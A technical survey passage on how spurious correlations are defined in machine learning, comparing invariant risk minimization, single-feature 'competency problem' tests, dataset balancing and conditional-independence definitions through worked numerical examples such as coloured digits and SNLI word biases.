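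A spurious feature can satisfy the condition in IRM when each of its values occurs in only one environment. The two hospitals described earlier put the metal token on opposite sides and have pneumonia rates of 30% and 10%. A rule that predicts 30% for "left" and 10% for "right" is the best rule based on the token in both hospitals, so the token satisfies the condition even though it is clearly spurious. The token would fail the condition only if the data included a third hospital that put it on the same side as one of these two but had a different rate of pneumonia.

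Someone with only one dataset might try to create environments by splitting it. A random split is useless, because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting by a feature can produce different environments but may also lead to the wrong conclusion about which correlations are stable. For example, suppose the researcher takes the digits from the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and splits them by colour. A digit of shape 1 has label 1 with probability 96.4% in the red group and 25% in the green group, so shape now looks unstable. Peters and colleagues show that a split is safe if it uses a variable that the label does not affect, directly or indirectly. Choosing such a variable requires some causal knowledge.

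Researchers who design environments often also need to know in advance which correlations are spurious. For example, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, tests IRM on training sets built to vary in the strength of their spurious correlations. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it requires that prior knowledge.

David Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, still defends the idea behind it in *Against All Likelihood* (2026). He argues that we should judge a statement's truth by whether it holds across relevant changes of environment, not by the probability a model assigns to it. He builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that objective facts are those that stay the same under all "admissible" transformations. He also says the problem can be set up in two equivalent ways, by deciding which transformations are relevant or by deciding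 which variables belong in the law. On this account, choosing the admissible environments already involves judging which features matter. This fits Eisenstein's view that spuriousness has no meaning without knowledge of the task.

### A cause that fails the test

A direct cause can also have an unstable correlation with its effect. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch on each floor and is lit only when both switches are in the same position. X is +1 if the downstairs switch is up and −1 if it is down, and H is the same for the upstairs switch. If Y is +1 when the lamp is lit and −1 when it is dark, then Y = X × H.

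The data include the positions of the downstairs switch and the state of the lamp, but not the positions of the upstairs switch. In one house, the upstairs switch is up 90% of the time, regardless of the downstairs switch's position. In another house, it is up 60% of the time. When the downstairs switch is up, the lamp is therefore on with probability 90% in the first house and 60% in the second, and E[Y | X = +1] falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The downstairs switch clearly causes the lamp to turn on or off, since flipping it always changes the lamp, but their correlation is spurious under the stability definition because it differs between the houses.

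Peters and colleagues warn that an incomplete set of direct causes may fail their test. If the data included both switches, the pair would determine the lamp exactly in both houses and pass. A defender of the definition could also argue that moving from one house to the other is not a valid intervention, because it changes the lamp's average response to its only recorded parent. Both points are correct, but neither helps someone who doesn't know about the upstairs switch. The numbers would be the same if X were an effect of the label, like the colour of the digits, and agreed with it 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other.

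Some hidden causes don't create this problem. If Y were X + H, with H independent of X and averaging zero, the spread of H could differ between environments without affecting E[Y | X]. In the lamp example, however, H changes the effect of X.

The verdict is more reasonable as a guide to whether a model should rely on the switch. In a third house, where the upstairs switch is up only 10% of the time, someone who guessed that the lamp was on whenever the downstairs switch was up would usually be wrong. The example is therefore a stronger objection to using stability as a test of causation than to treating instability as a warning against relying on a correlation.

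### Stable features can still disappoint

Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which IRM selects the worse of two stable features even with sufficient information. The label is −1 or +1, and X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and +1. In every environment, E[Y | X₁] = 0.3 X₁ and E[Y | X₂] = 0.3 X₂, so each feature is stable on its own, but the two together are not.

X₂ is less useful for prediction in environments where it is more often 0. If a number θ describes the environment, X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ. The rule based on X₁ has an error of 0.47 in every environment. The rule based on X₂ has an error of 0.47 + 0.09θ, so it is more accurate than the X₁ rule when θ is negative and less accurate when θ is positive. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses X₂. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0 and carries almost no information, so the error rises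 to 0.50, the same as with no features.

The differences are small, but a better algorithm would not remove them, because IRM solves its problem correctly here. A stable E[Y | feature] only guarantees that each value of the feature corresponds to the same average Y across environments, and the informative values may still become rare.

### What training environments cannot reveal

Other failures occur because the training environments don't show what varies across the full set of environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analyse this gap in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and the core features have the same relation to it in every environment. The other features, which they call environmental, have a relation to the label that differs between environments. They avoid calling these features "spurious" because the label causes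 them, so in their view the resulting correlation is not spurious.

For linear models, they proved that if there are more training environments than environmental features, the solution to the IRM problem uses only the core features, barring special coincidences. If there are as many or fewer, the solution with the lowest training error uses some of the environmental features.

The simplest example has two environmental features, A and B, and two training environments. Each feature equals the label times a strength, plus independent noise of variance 1.

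| Environment | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second training environment | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| New environment | −3 | −1 | −4 |

A and B are each unstable, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both training environments. The sign of the sum predicts the label correctly 99.8% of the time in those environments and 0.2% of the time in the new one. A third training environment, where A and B had strengths of 2 and 3, would have exposed the problem, because the sum would have a strength of 5 and no other weighted sum would be stable in all three. Photographs may have thousands of environmental features, but few datasets come from thousands of environments.

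For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even many environments may not be enough. They construct a model that uses only the core features on inputs that resemble the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on all others. Its IRMv1 penalty is tiny when there are many environmental features. If the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough in a new environment, the model gets more than 97% of the inputs wrong. The theorem proves only that such a model exists, and training may not find it. Still, a low penalty in training is not evidence that a model will work well in a very different environment.

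Comparing environments also helps only if the spurious correlation differs in strength between them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), studies a linear model in which the label produces the spurious features with a strength that may vary between environments. If the strength never varies, no amount of data can identify the core features. With the coloured digits, this would happen if the colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training environments, because colour would then be a stable predictor.

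When the environments do differ, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, under their assumptions. Doubling the difference cuts the data needed to about a quarter, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. On a version of the coloured digits, they measured accuracy on the group of images where each model did worst. IRM scored 61% when the training environments had the same colour correlation and 84% when they differed strongly. Ordinary training also improved, from 54% to 76%, so most of the gain came from the more varied data rather than from IRM.

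Kamath and colleagues ask when a relation that is stable in training will stay stable elsewhere. If a single number, such as the share of red digits, describes each environment and the probabilities depend on it continuously, even infinitely many training environments covering a quarter of the number's range may not show what happens in the rest. If the probabilities instead follow an analytic function, such as a polynomial, and features and labels take finitely many values, almost any two distinct environments are enough. This assumption is strong because an analytic function's values in the observed range determine its values everywhere else, and few people could guarantee that hospitals or countries vary in this way.

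### When the algorithm is at fault

The practical version of IRM can fail even when the definition picks out the right feature and the training environments are sufficient. Kamath and colleagues show this with the two-feature version of the coloured digits, labelled −1 or +1. The shape now disagrees with the label only 10% of the time. The colour disagrees 20% in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. They measure the error as half the average squared difference between prediction and label.

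| Environment | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | Linear IRM | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour disagrees 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, colour disagrees 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, colour disagrees 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM finds the shape rule, which has the same error in every environment. Linear IRM, which IRMv1 approaches as the penalty weight λ grows, has a higher test error than ordinary training because it relies even more on colour.

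Linear IRM goes wrong because it only checks whether multiplying all the predictions by the same number would reduce the error. It predicts 0.956 when shape and colour both point to label +1, and 0.294 when only the shape does. In the first training environment, the true averages for these two kinds of image are 0.946 and 0.385. One prediction is too high and the other is too low, so scaling them all up or down doesn't reduce the error. The same happens in the second environment, where the true averages are 0.929 and 0.5. Linear IRM therefore doesn't detect that E[Y | features] differs between the environments.

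Adding any number of training environments in which the colour disagrees less than 28% of the time does not help, because linear IRM still chooses the same rule. In experiments with real networks, the failure was milder, and IRMv1 had about the same test error as ordinary training.

Sampling error causes another failure. In a finite dataset, the shape might disagree with the label in 24.5% of the images from one environment, 25.5% from another and 25.1% from a third, even though the true figure is 25% in every environment. No useful rule is then exactly stable. With figures like these, linear IRM ended up always predicting 0. Any practical method has to tolerate small differences, and the definition doesn't specify how small.

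### How hard is the search?

Even with perfect data, finding a stable set of features may take too long. Gu and colleagues studied a simple form of the problem with two environments, linear rules and exactly known variances and covariances. The task is to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. Checking one set is quick, but 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

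Gu and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems known to be difficult. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. The problem remains hard even when the data determine a unique right answer. By contrast, finding the best linear rule for all the features takes only routine arithmetic.

This result applies to the worst case. Zhou and colleagues list conditions that make the search easier, for example when only a few features matter or when each unstable feature can be identified by its own changing correlation with the label. As a simple diagnostic, they suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and checking how much it varies.

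That check suits their model, in which the core features have the same distribution everywhere, but it can mislead in other cases. In the example X₁ → Y → X₂, suppose the noise in Y has variance 1 and the variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 10. The correlation between X₁ and Y rises from 0.71 to 0.95, but the best prediction of Y from X₁ is still X₁ itself. X₁ is therefore not spurious under the stability definition, which requires only that E[Y | X₁] stay the same.

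## Is every correlation between a single feature and the label spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a definition in *Competency Problems* that, unlike the stability definition, works with a single dataset. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should carry information about the label. If xᵢ is the presence of a particular word, p(y | xᵢ) should be the same for every label y, so 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem and count every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. Eisenstein points out that their argument works equally well if the condition is independence, p(y | xᵢ) = p(y), which also covers tasks where some labels are more common than others.

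Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, so it predicts positive sentiment. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. In their view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in positive and negative reviews, while the meaning of a review depends on how its words combine. They accept that the correlation is useful when the only goal is to sort reviews accurately, but object to it when the goal is to build or test a machine that understands language.

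The restriction to language is important because without it, this definition would count the shape of the coloured digits as spurious along with their colour, since shape predicts the label on its own. The shape of a cow would also count as spurious for the same reason.

### How a biased collector creates a correlation

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how people bias a dataset. Suppose that in an unbiased source, half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Someone collecting reviews draws them at random and keeps most of them, but discards a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. If a fraction f of all reviews contain the word, then on each draw:

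- the collector keeps a positive review with the word with probability f/2;
- the collector keeps a negative review with the word with probability f(1 − r)/2.

The share of positive reviews among those with the word is therefore

p(positive | "amazing") = (f/2) / (f/2 + f(1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

The frequency f cancels out. If r is 0.5, for example, 1,000 reviews with the word shrink to 500 positive and 250 negative ones, so 66.7% of the remaining reviews are positive. The share rises from 50% when r is 0 to 100% when r is 1. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't help, because the share converges to 1/(2 − r).

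To detect such a bias, Gardner and colleagues use a standard significance test. If a word occurs n times and a fraction p̂ of its occurrences have a certain label, they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the fraction expected without bias. A large z means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### What the test found

They applied the test to SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Each example is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). To produce the data, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

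With three labels, p₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words and set the threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 1%, which requires a z of about 5. To count as biased, a word that occurs 100 times must then appear with one label about 57% of the time, while a word that occurs 10,000 times must do so only about 36% of the time.

A very large number of words exceeded the threshold. One of the most extreme was "nobody", which Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found in 2,368 training examples that were contradictions and only 13 that were not. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), this is probably because negating a caption is an easy way to write a false sentence. But the highest z values for the neutral label belonged to "for"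 and "to", which are very common words only slightly associated with one label. Earlier analyses had missed many such words because they ranked words by the strength of the association.

Trained models pick up these preferences. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, with no other text, to a language model trained on SNLI. The model assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher, on average, for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

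Replacing the crowd workers with language models makes the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so could not do the task properly, chose the right label 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. In the data written by GPT-4, "swimming" occurred more than 16,000 times, 92% of them in contradictions.

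The test is limited because it measures the strength of the evidence for a bias, not the size of the bias. If a collector discards only 2% of the negative reviews with a certain word, 50.5% of the remaining reviews with that word are positive. In a test of that one word at the 1% level, the threshold for bias is 53.7% positive with 1,000 occurrences but 50.4% with 100,000. The test therefore flags this bias only in the larger dataset, although it matters equally little in both.

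Gardner and colleagues also make an exception to their own rule. They tested whether a verb and a preposition together predict which word a phrase modifies. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" modifies the verb, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" modifies the noun. When the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", the phrase almost always modifies the noun. They say that this correlation is not an artifact because English grammar nearly dictates the answer, which they could not have learned from the statistics alone.

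### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein examines the proposal with an artificial grammar that generates short restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a verb phrase ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective phrase ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The sentiment depends only on the last two parts. The grammar chooses the subject and the sentiment together, with these probabilities:

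| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

A review of pizza is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, this is 80%, so "pizza" predicts positive sentiment. Yet changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. The label is counterfactually invariant to the subject, although the two are correlated. Eisenstein wants to remove this kind of correlation because it could easily reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi. If α were −0.6, only 20% of pizza reviews would be positive.

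He then shows that a word can also be uncorrelated with the sentiment even though changing it reverses the sentiment. In this part of the grammar, a positive review says "was delicious" with probability β₊ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative review says "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. Half of all reviews are positive, so Bayes' rule gives

p(positive | "wasn't") = (1 − β₊) / (2 − β₊ − β₋)

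p(positive | "delicious") = β₊ / (1 + β₊ − β₋).

| β₊ | β₋ | Positive, given "wasn't" | Positive, given "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, people rarely use negation, and they use it equally often in praise and in complaints. Negation is therefore uninformative, but "delicious" is a strong clue. In the second row, people usually complain by saying that the food wasn't delicious, so "delicious" is uninformative and negation is the clue. Both are uninformative only in the last row. Even there, replacing "wasn't" with "was", or "delicious" with "disappointing", reverses the sentiment of every sentence. The staircase lamp with two switches works the same way.

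The grammar therefore meets Gardner and colleagues' requirement only if α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 1/2. Eisenstein argues that these conditions become less plausible from the subject to the adjective. People would have to say "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", and a dataset in which they don't isn't biased in any ordinary sense. A larger grammar would add more conditions, so real text will almost never meet them all. Gardner and colleagues attribute the correlations to bias in how people collect or write the data, but Eisenstein considers this explanation too narrow.

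If almost every word is correlated with the label, a designer can't use the correlations to identify which words are a problem. Eisenstein therefore thinks a definition of spuriousness needs knowledge of the task. For example, someone has to know that the actors in a film shouldn't affect how we read the sentiment of a review, even if films with certain actors do get better reviews. He also admits that his causal test doesn't distinguish "wasn't" from "delicious", because changing either one changes the label, whereas many researchers worry specifically about models that associate negation with one label. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) class negation words as necessary but not sufficient for the right prediction.

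*UNMASK* adopts the single-feature criterion. In each of two collections of film reviews, it found ten word features that strongly predicted the sentiment. Thirteen of the 20 were common enough for a further test, which removed the feature from a review while keeping the sentiment the same. The trained model's predictions hardly changed, so the test classified none of the 13 as shortcuts. The paper calls this correct, on the grounds that sentiment words are what the task measures.

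### Too little balancing and too much

A team that accepts Gardner and colleagues' definition has to remove single-word correlations from its data. One method is to make small edits to existing examples and label them again. Suppose 67% of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. If the editors keep that word but reverse the sentiment of every review, the share falls to 33%, which is just as biased in the other direction. If they reverse half of the reviews, it falls to 50%. Gardner and colleagues prove a general version of this result under strong independence assumptions. They also examined real edits to a set of yes-or-no questions, where the edits involving a typical word changed the answer 43% of the time and almost all words ended up within the range expected by chance. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many biased words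 as the originals.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words isn't enough. Their example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the condition. A model can still classify every phrase correctly by memorizing the word pairs. Such a model will label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and it will have no basis for classifying "good" alone. If a single word is spurious because context can reverse its meaning, then the pair "very good" is spurious for the same reason.

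But balancing the pairs as well can remove what the model should learn. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two binary inputs and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so its four cases are 00 → 0, 01 → 1, 10 → 1 and 11 → 0. Neither input alone predicts the answer, which depends on both. To balance the pairs, Schwartz and Stanovsky add the same four cases with an extra symbol in front and the opposite answers, such as \*00 → 1. Every pair of digits now occurs once with each answer.

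A model could still learn from these eight cases to reverse the answer whenever the extra symbol is present, so Schwartz and Stanovsky are not quite right that no model could learn the function from them. Their general point still holds. If the longest text in a dataset has n words and a team balances every combination of up to n words, even complete texts no longer predict their labels, so there is nothing left to learn. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

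Balancing single words can even make word pairs more informative about the label. Serrano and colleagues weighted the training examples so that thousands of words would be equally associated with every label. This reduced the imbalance in three datasets, and they then checked 200 random word pairs in each. The table shows the average deviation from balance in percentage points.

| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Pairs, before | Pairs, after |
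|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP (are the two questions duplicates?) | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

Language models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data were still clearly more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label. On QNLI, the evidence of bias was weak before the reweighting and disappeared after it. The pairs may explain the remaining bias. A lack of variety may also explain it, since giving more weight to the 13 unusual examples with "nobody" doesn't add any new ones.

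Benchmarks for newer models have similar problems. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) note that Gardner and colleagues' test considers only one feature at a time. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on combinations of words and word pairs from 19 benchmarks for large language models. In several benchmarks, these classifiers predicted the right answers well above chance, although they could not do the reasoning that the questions were meant to test. It remained uncertain whether the language models used the same clues.

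Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. The right answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" depends on the year, or on whether the conversation is about a television series. Without context, a person names the current president, but a model trained on perfectly balanced data would have no such default. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, where they think designers have good reason to prevent a default.

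### Correlations that cancel out

The definition counts too many correlations as spurious, but it can also miss an unstable one. Suppose a feature agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 30% of the time in another. Each environment supplies 1,000 examples, half of them with label 1.

| | Label 1, feature present | Label 0, feature present |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 350 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
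| Second environment | 150 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |

The feature is independent of the label in the pooled data, so it passes the test of Gardner and colleagues. But it is spurious under the stability definition, because its correlation with the label reverses.

Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, trains a neural network to infer logical rules from examples. Each artificial training set deliberately includes three such features, which agree with the label 30% of the time in the first half of the examples and 70% in the second. Phua then shuffles the examples to hide the boundary between the halves. The network has to learn to reject features that work in one half and fail in the other.

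How much harm such a feature can do depends on what other information the input contains. If nothing in the input reveals the environment, a rule based on the feature is right only half the time in training, so using it does not help the model fit the training data. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) has a similar result for linear models. Its method does not have to detect a set of misleading variables if their correlations with the part of the label that the core features leave unexplained cancel across environments.

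But suppose the environments are two hospitals, and each prints its logo on its scans. A model can then predict the label that the feature indicates on scans with one logo and the opposite label on scans with the other, which makes it right 70% of the time. The logo is also independent of the label, so both features pass the test even though together they help predict the label, as in XOR.

The cancellation also depends on the proportion of examples from each environment. If three quarters came from the first environment, the feature would agree with the label 60% of the time and fail the test, even though neither environment had changed. A designer can choose the proportions deliberately. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) shows that mixing subsets with opposite correlations in the right proportions can make an unstable correlation vanish.

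The coloured digits show that a dataset can be good for training even when the single-feature definition misclassifies its features. In an equal mixture of the 90% training environment and the 10% test environment, colour agrees with the label half the time and adds no information about the label beyond what shape provides. This mixture would be good training data for a model that should ignore colour. But shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time, so the single-feature definition would classify shape as spurious and colour as acceptable.

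## Is a feature spurious if it adds nothing once the core features are known?

The single-feature definition misclassifies the shape of the digits because it considers each feature in isolation. The fourth definition compares a feature with the ones that the designer wants the model to use. If C stands for the core features, another feature S is spurious if it correlates with the label but carries no further information about it once you know C:

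P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | S, C) = P(Y | C).

In the gas grill example, the knob is spurious if the flame is the core feature.

This definition is appealing because it identifies when a feature S predicts the label only through its correlation with the core features C. If that correlation breaks, S stops being useful, but a model that uses C correctly is unaffected. Until then, that model loses nothing by ignoring S. Simon applied the same test to marriage and candy, with age as the third variable.

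The test doesn't need a causal graph or a second environment, but the designer has to choose the core features and measure them. The data don't always help with that choice. If two features always agree, neither adds anything once the other is known, so calling either one core makes the other spurious.

### Two ways to colour a digit

In the coloured digits, random noise flips a quarter of the labels. The colour is then copied from the final label and changed with a probability of 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Suppose we instead copy the colour from the shape, before the noise, and change it with the same probabilities.

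The colour now agrees with the label if both match the shape or if neither does. In the first training environment, this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. The probability is 65% in the second training environment and 30% in the test environment. The table gives the probability that the label is 1.

| What the model knows | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
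|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | 65% | 30% |
| Shape 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape 1 and red | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape 1 and green | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Colour predicts the label on its own but adds nothing to shape, so it is spurious under the conditional-independence definition.

In the original version, colour does add information beyond shape, because it indicates whether the noise probably flipped the label. The definition therefore no longer classifies colour as spurious. This is awkward because the original version is the standard example of a spurious correlation. Colour also does more harm in this version, because a model has to use it to reach the lowest training error.

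### Fully and partially informative features

The same distinction is central to *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021). Invariant features predict the label in the same way in every environment. They are fully informative if, in every environment, the rest of the input adds no information about the label once they are known, and partially informative otherwise. Shape is fully informative when the colour is a copy of the shape, and partially informative when the colour is a copy of the noisy label. Ahuja and colleagues think invariant features are fully informative in most human-labelled datasets, because annotators look at the object and ignore the background unless the object is blurred.

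When shape is only partly informative, ordinary training (ERM) fails because it uses the extra information in the colour. IRM can succeed if there are enough environments and they vary enough.

When shape is fully informative, the two methods tend to succeed or fail together. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues had already proved in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) that, in this case, both methods approach the same ideal rule as the data grow and need similar amounts of data to do so. Their proof assumes that every possible input can occur in every environment.

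The 2021 paper shows what can happen without that assumption. In its simplest example, the label always equals the shape value and usually equals the colour value, which is 0 for green and 1 for red. Suppose a rule predicts label 1 when shape + 0.5 × colour is more than 0.75. The rule is always right in training, because the sum is 0 or 0.5 for digits of shape 0 and 1 or 1.5 for digits of shape 1. It also satisfies the IRM condition, since no other rule makes fewer errors in any training environment. But if a new environment contains a stronger red with the value 2, a digit of shape 0 in that red has a sum of 1, and the rule wrongly predicts label 1.

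Adding training environments with the same two colours would not reveal the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested that ordinary training suits tasks where some rule makes no errors in any environment, provided the data come from many environments. This example shows that those environments must also cover the colours that appear after training. In a linear regression with fully informative features, by contrast, ERM and IRM both find the right rule even without such coverage.

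Ahuja and colleagues propose adding an information bottleneck, a penalty that favours rules whose internal values carry less information. In the example, the sum with colour has four possible values and shape alone has two, so the penalty favours shape. They tested this on two sets of coloured digits, the original two-class version and a ten-class version in which each class had its own colour. In the ten-class version, colour added nothing once the digit was known. Colours always matched the digits in one training environment and matched at least 90% of the time in the other, but were random in the test.

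| Training method | Ten classes, shape fully informative | Two classes, shape partially informative |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| IRM | 61.5% | 67.0% |
| ERM with bottleneck | 71.8% | 50.2% |
| IRM with bottleneck | 71.8% | 67.7% |
| ERM trained on random colours | 99.0% | 70.4% |

These test accuracies fit the theory, but the two-class results depend on settings chosen with data from the test environment. When the settings were chosen using only training data, the first four methods all scored between 16% and 19% on the two-class task.

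The ten-class results also show that networks use colour even when it is redundant in principle. One possible reason is that networks identify shape imperfectly. Suppose we copy the colour from the shape, as in the first table, and a network misclassifies the shape of one digit in ten, regardless of colour. In the first training environment, a digit that the network classifies as shape 1 then has label 1 with probability 74% if it is red and 50% if it is green. Colour therefore helps predict the label when combined with the network's estimate of the shape, although it would not help if the true shape were known. Anyone who tests the definition with imperfect measurements of the core features faces the same problem.

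### Invariance belongs to sets of features

When the colour is a copy of the shape, colour alone is an unstable predictor of the label, but shape and colour together are a stable one. In that case, a digit of shape 1 has label 1 with probability 75% in every environment, whatever its colour. When the colour is a copy of the noisy label instead, shape and colour together are an unstable predictor.

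Calling a single feature invariant is therefore incomplete without saying which other features are used with it. An unstable feature can become stable when combined with another, like one switch of the staircase lamp when the data include the other switch. Two features can also be stable separately but unstable together, as in the example by Kamath and colleagues where IRM chose the worse one.

This makes the stability definition harder to apply to individual features. If the colour is a copy of the shape, both "shape" and "shape and colour" pass the stability test, and their best rules have the same error. Stability then gives no reason to drop colour. The method of Peters and colleagues would still not report colour, because shape alone passes the test.

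A designer may still want to drop colour from a stable set of features, because a smaller set gives an imperfect model fewer ways to go wrong. The rule that failed on the stronger red used a stable pair but combined the two features badly.

### Separate conditions for training and deployment

One way to bring back the original coloured digits is to require conditional independence only where the model will be used. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature by two conditions:

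- in training, it carries information about the label that the core features lack;
- in deployment, it carries no such information.

The colour in the original version meets both conditions if the digits have random colours in deployment.

Tanaka and colleagues use the deployment condition to calculate the cost of relying on such a feature. Let h be the model's prediction and h̄ its average over the deployment values of the spurious feature, with the core features held fixed. The mean squared error in deployment is then

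E[(h − Y)²] = E[(h̄ − Y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The last term measures how much the spurious feature changes the predictions. It can only add to the error, because these changes are unrelated to the label once the core features are fixed.

For example, suppose a model learns the best rule for the first training environment of the original coloured digits. For shape 1, it predicts 0.964 if the digit is red and 0.25 if it is green. With random colours, its average prediction for that shape is 0.607. Its total error in deployment is about 0.34, of which 0.13 arises because its predictions change with colour. The remaining 0.21 is still higher than the best shape rule's error of 0.19, because the average prediction is 0.607 when it should be 0.75.

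The formula fails if the correlation reverses instead of disappearing. In the usual test environment, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the two terms add up to 0.38 but the model's error is 0.59. Colour still carries information about the label there, but the model relies on the original correlation, which now points to the wrong label. The reversed correlation therefore doesn't meet the deployment condition either.

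| How the colour arises | Adds to shape in training? | Adds to shape in deployment? | Spurious if it must add nothing in training | Spurious under both of Tanaka and colleagues' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the shape | No | No | Yes | No |
| Copy of the label, random in deployment | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Copy of the label, reversed in deployment | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A broader definition could keep the deployment condition and require only that the feature correlate with the label in training. It would cover the top two rows but still miss the reversed colour, the most dangerous of the three cases. Including that case would require counting any change in what the feature adds, which would again make it a definition based on stability.

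Tanaka and colleagues also tested their idea outside image recognition, by training a network to predict how often one optimization algorithm beats another on a given problem. Both algorithms only compare candidate solutions to see which is better. Stretching the scale of the scores without changing their order therefore doesn't affect the algorithms, but it changes 23 of the 59 features that describe a problem.

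The network's R², the share of variation that its predictions explain, fell from 0.85 on the original problems to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A network that used only the other 36 features scored 0.45 on both. The drop is clear evidence that the first network relied on the scale, since stretching changed nothing relevant to the algorithms. It is less certain that the smaller set would also predict better on other families of problems, because resampling the 24 functions behind the test made that comparison inconclusive.

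The team got better results by calculating the features from the ranks of the scores than by removing the 23 features. With ranks, the network scored 0.66 on both sets of problems. Some of the removed features had evidently contained useful information mixed with the irrelevant scale.

### Features that help without predicting

A feature can also be uncorrelated with the label and still add information once the core features are known. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor variable in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. Age alone doesn't predict the disease, but it helps a model judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual.

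Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*, give a numerical version with a nuisance variable Z:

- X₁ = Z + noise
- X₂ = Y − Z + noise

Neither X₁ nor Y causes the other, but adding X₁ to X₂ cancels Z and leaves Y plus noise. Suppose Y and Z are independent with variance 1 and each noise term has variance 0.1. The best linear rule has a mean squared error of 0.52 with X₂ alone and 0.16 with both features. Removing X₁ because it has no causal link to Y would therefore more than triple the error.

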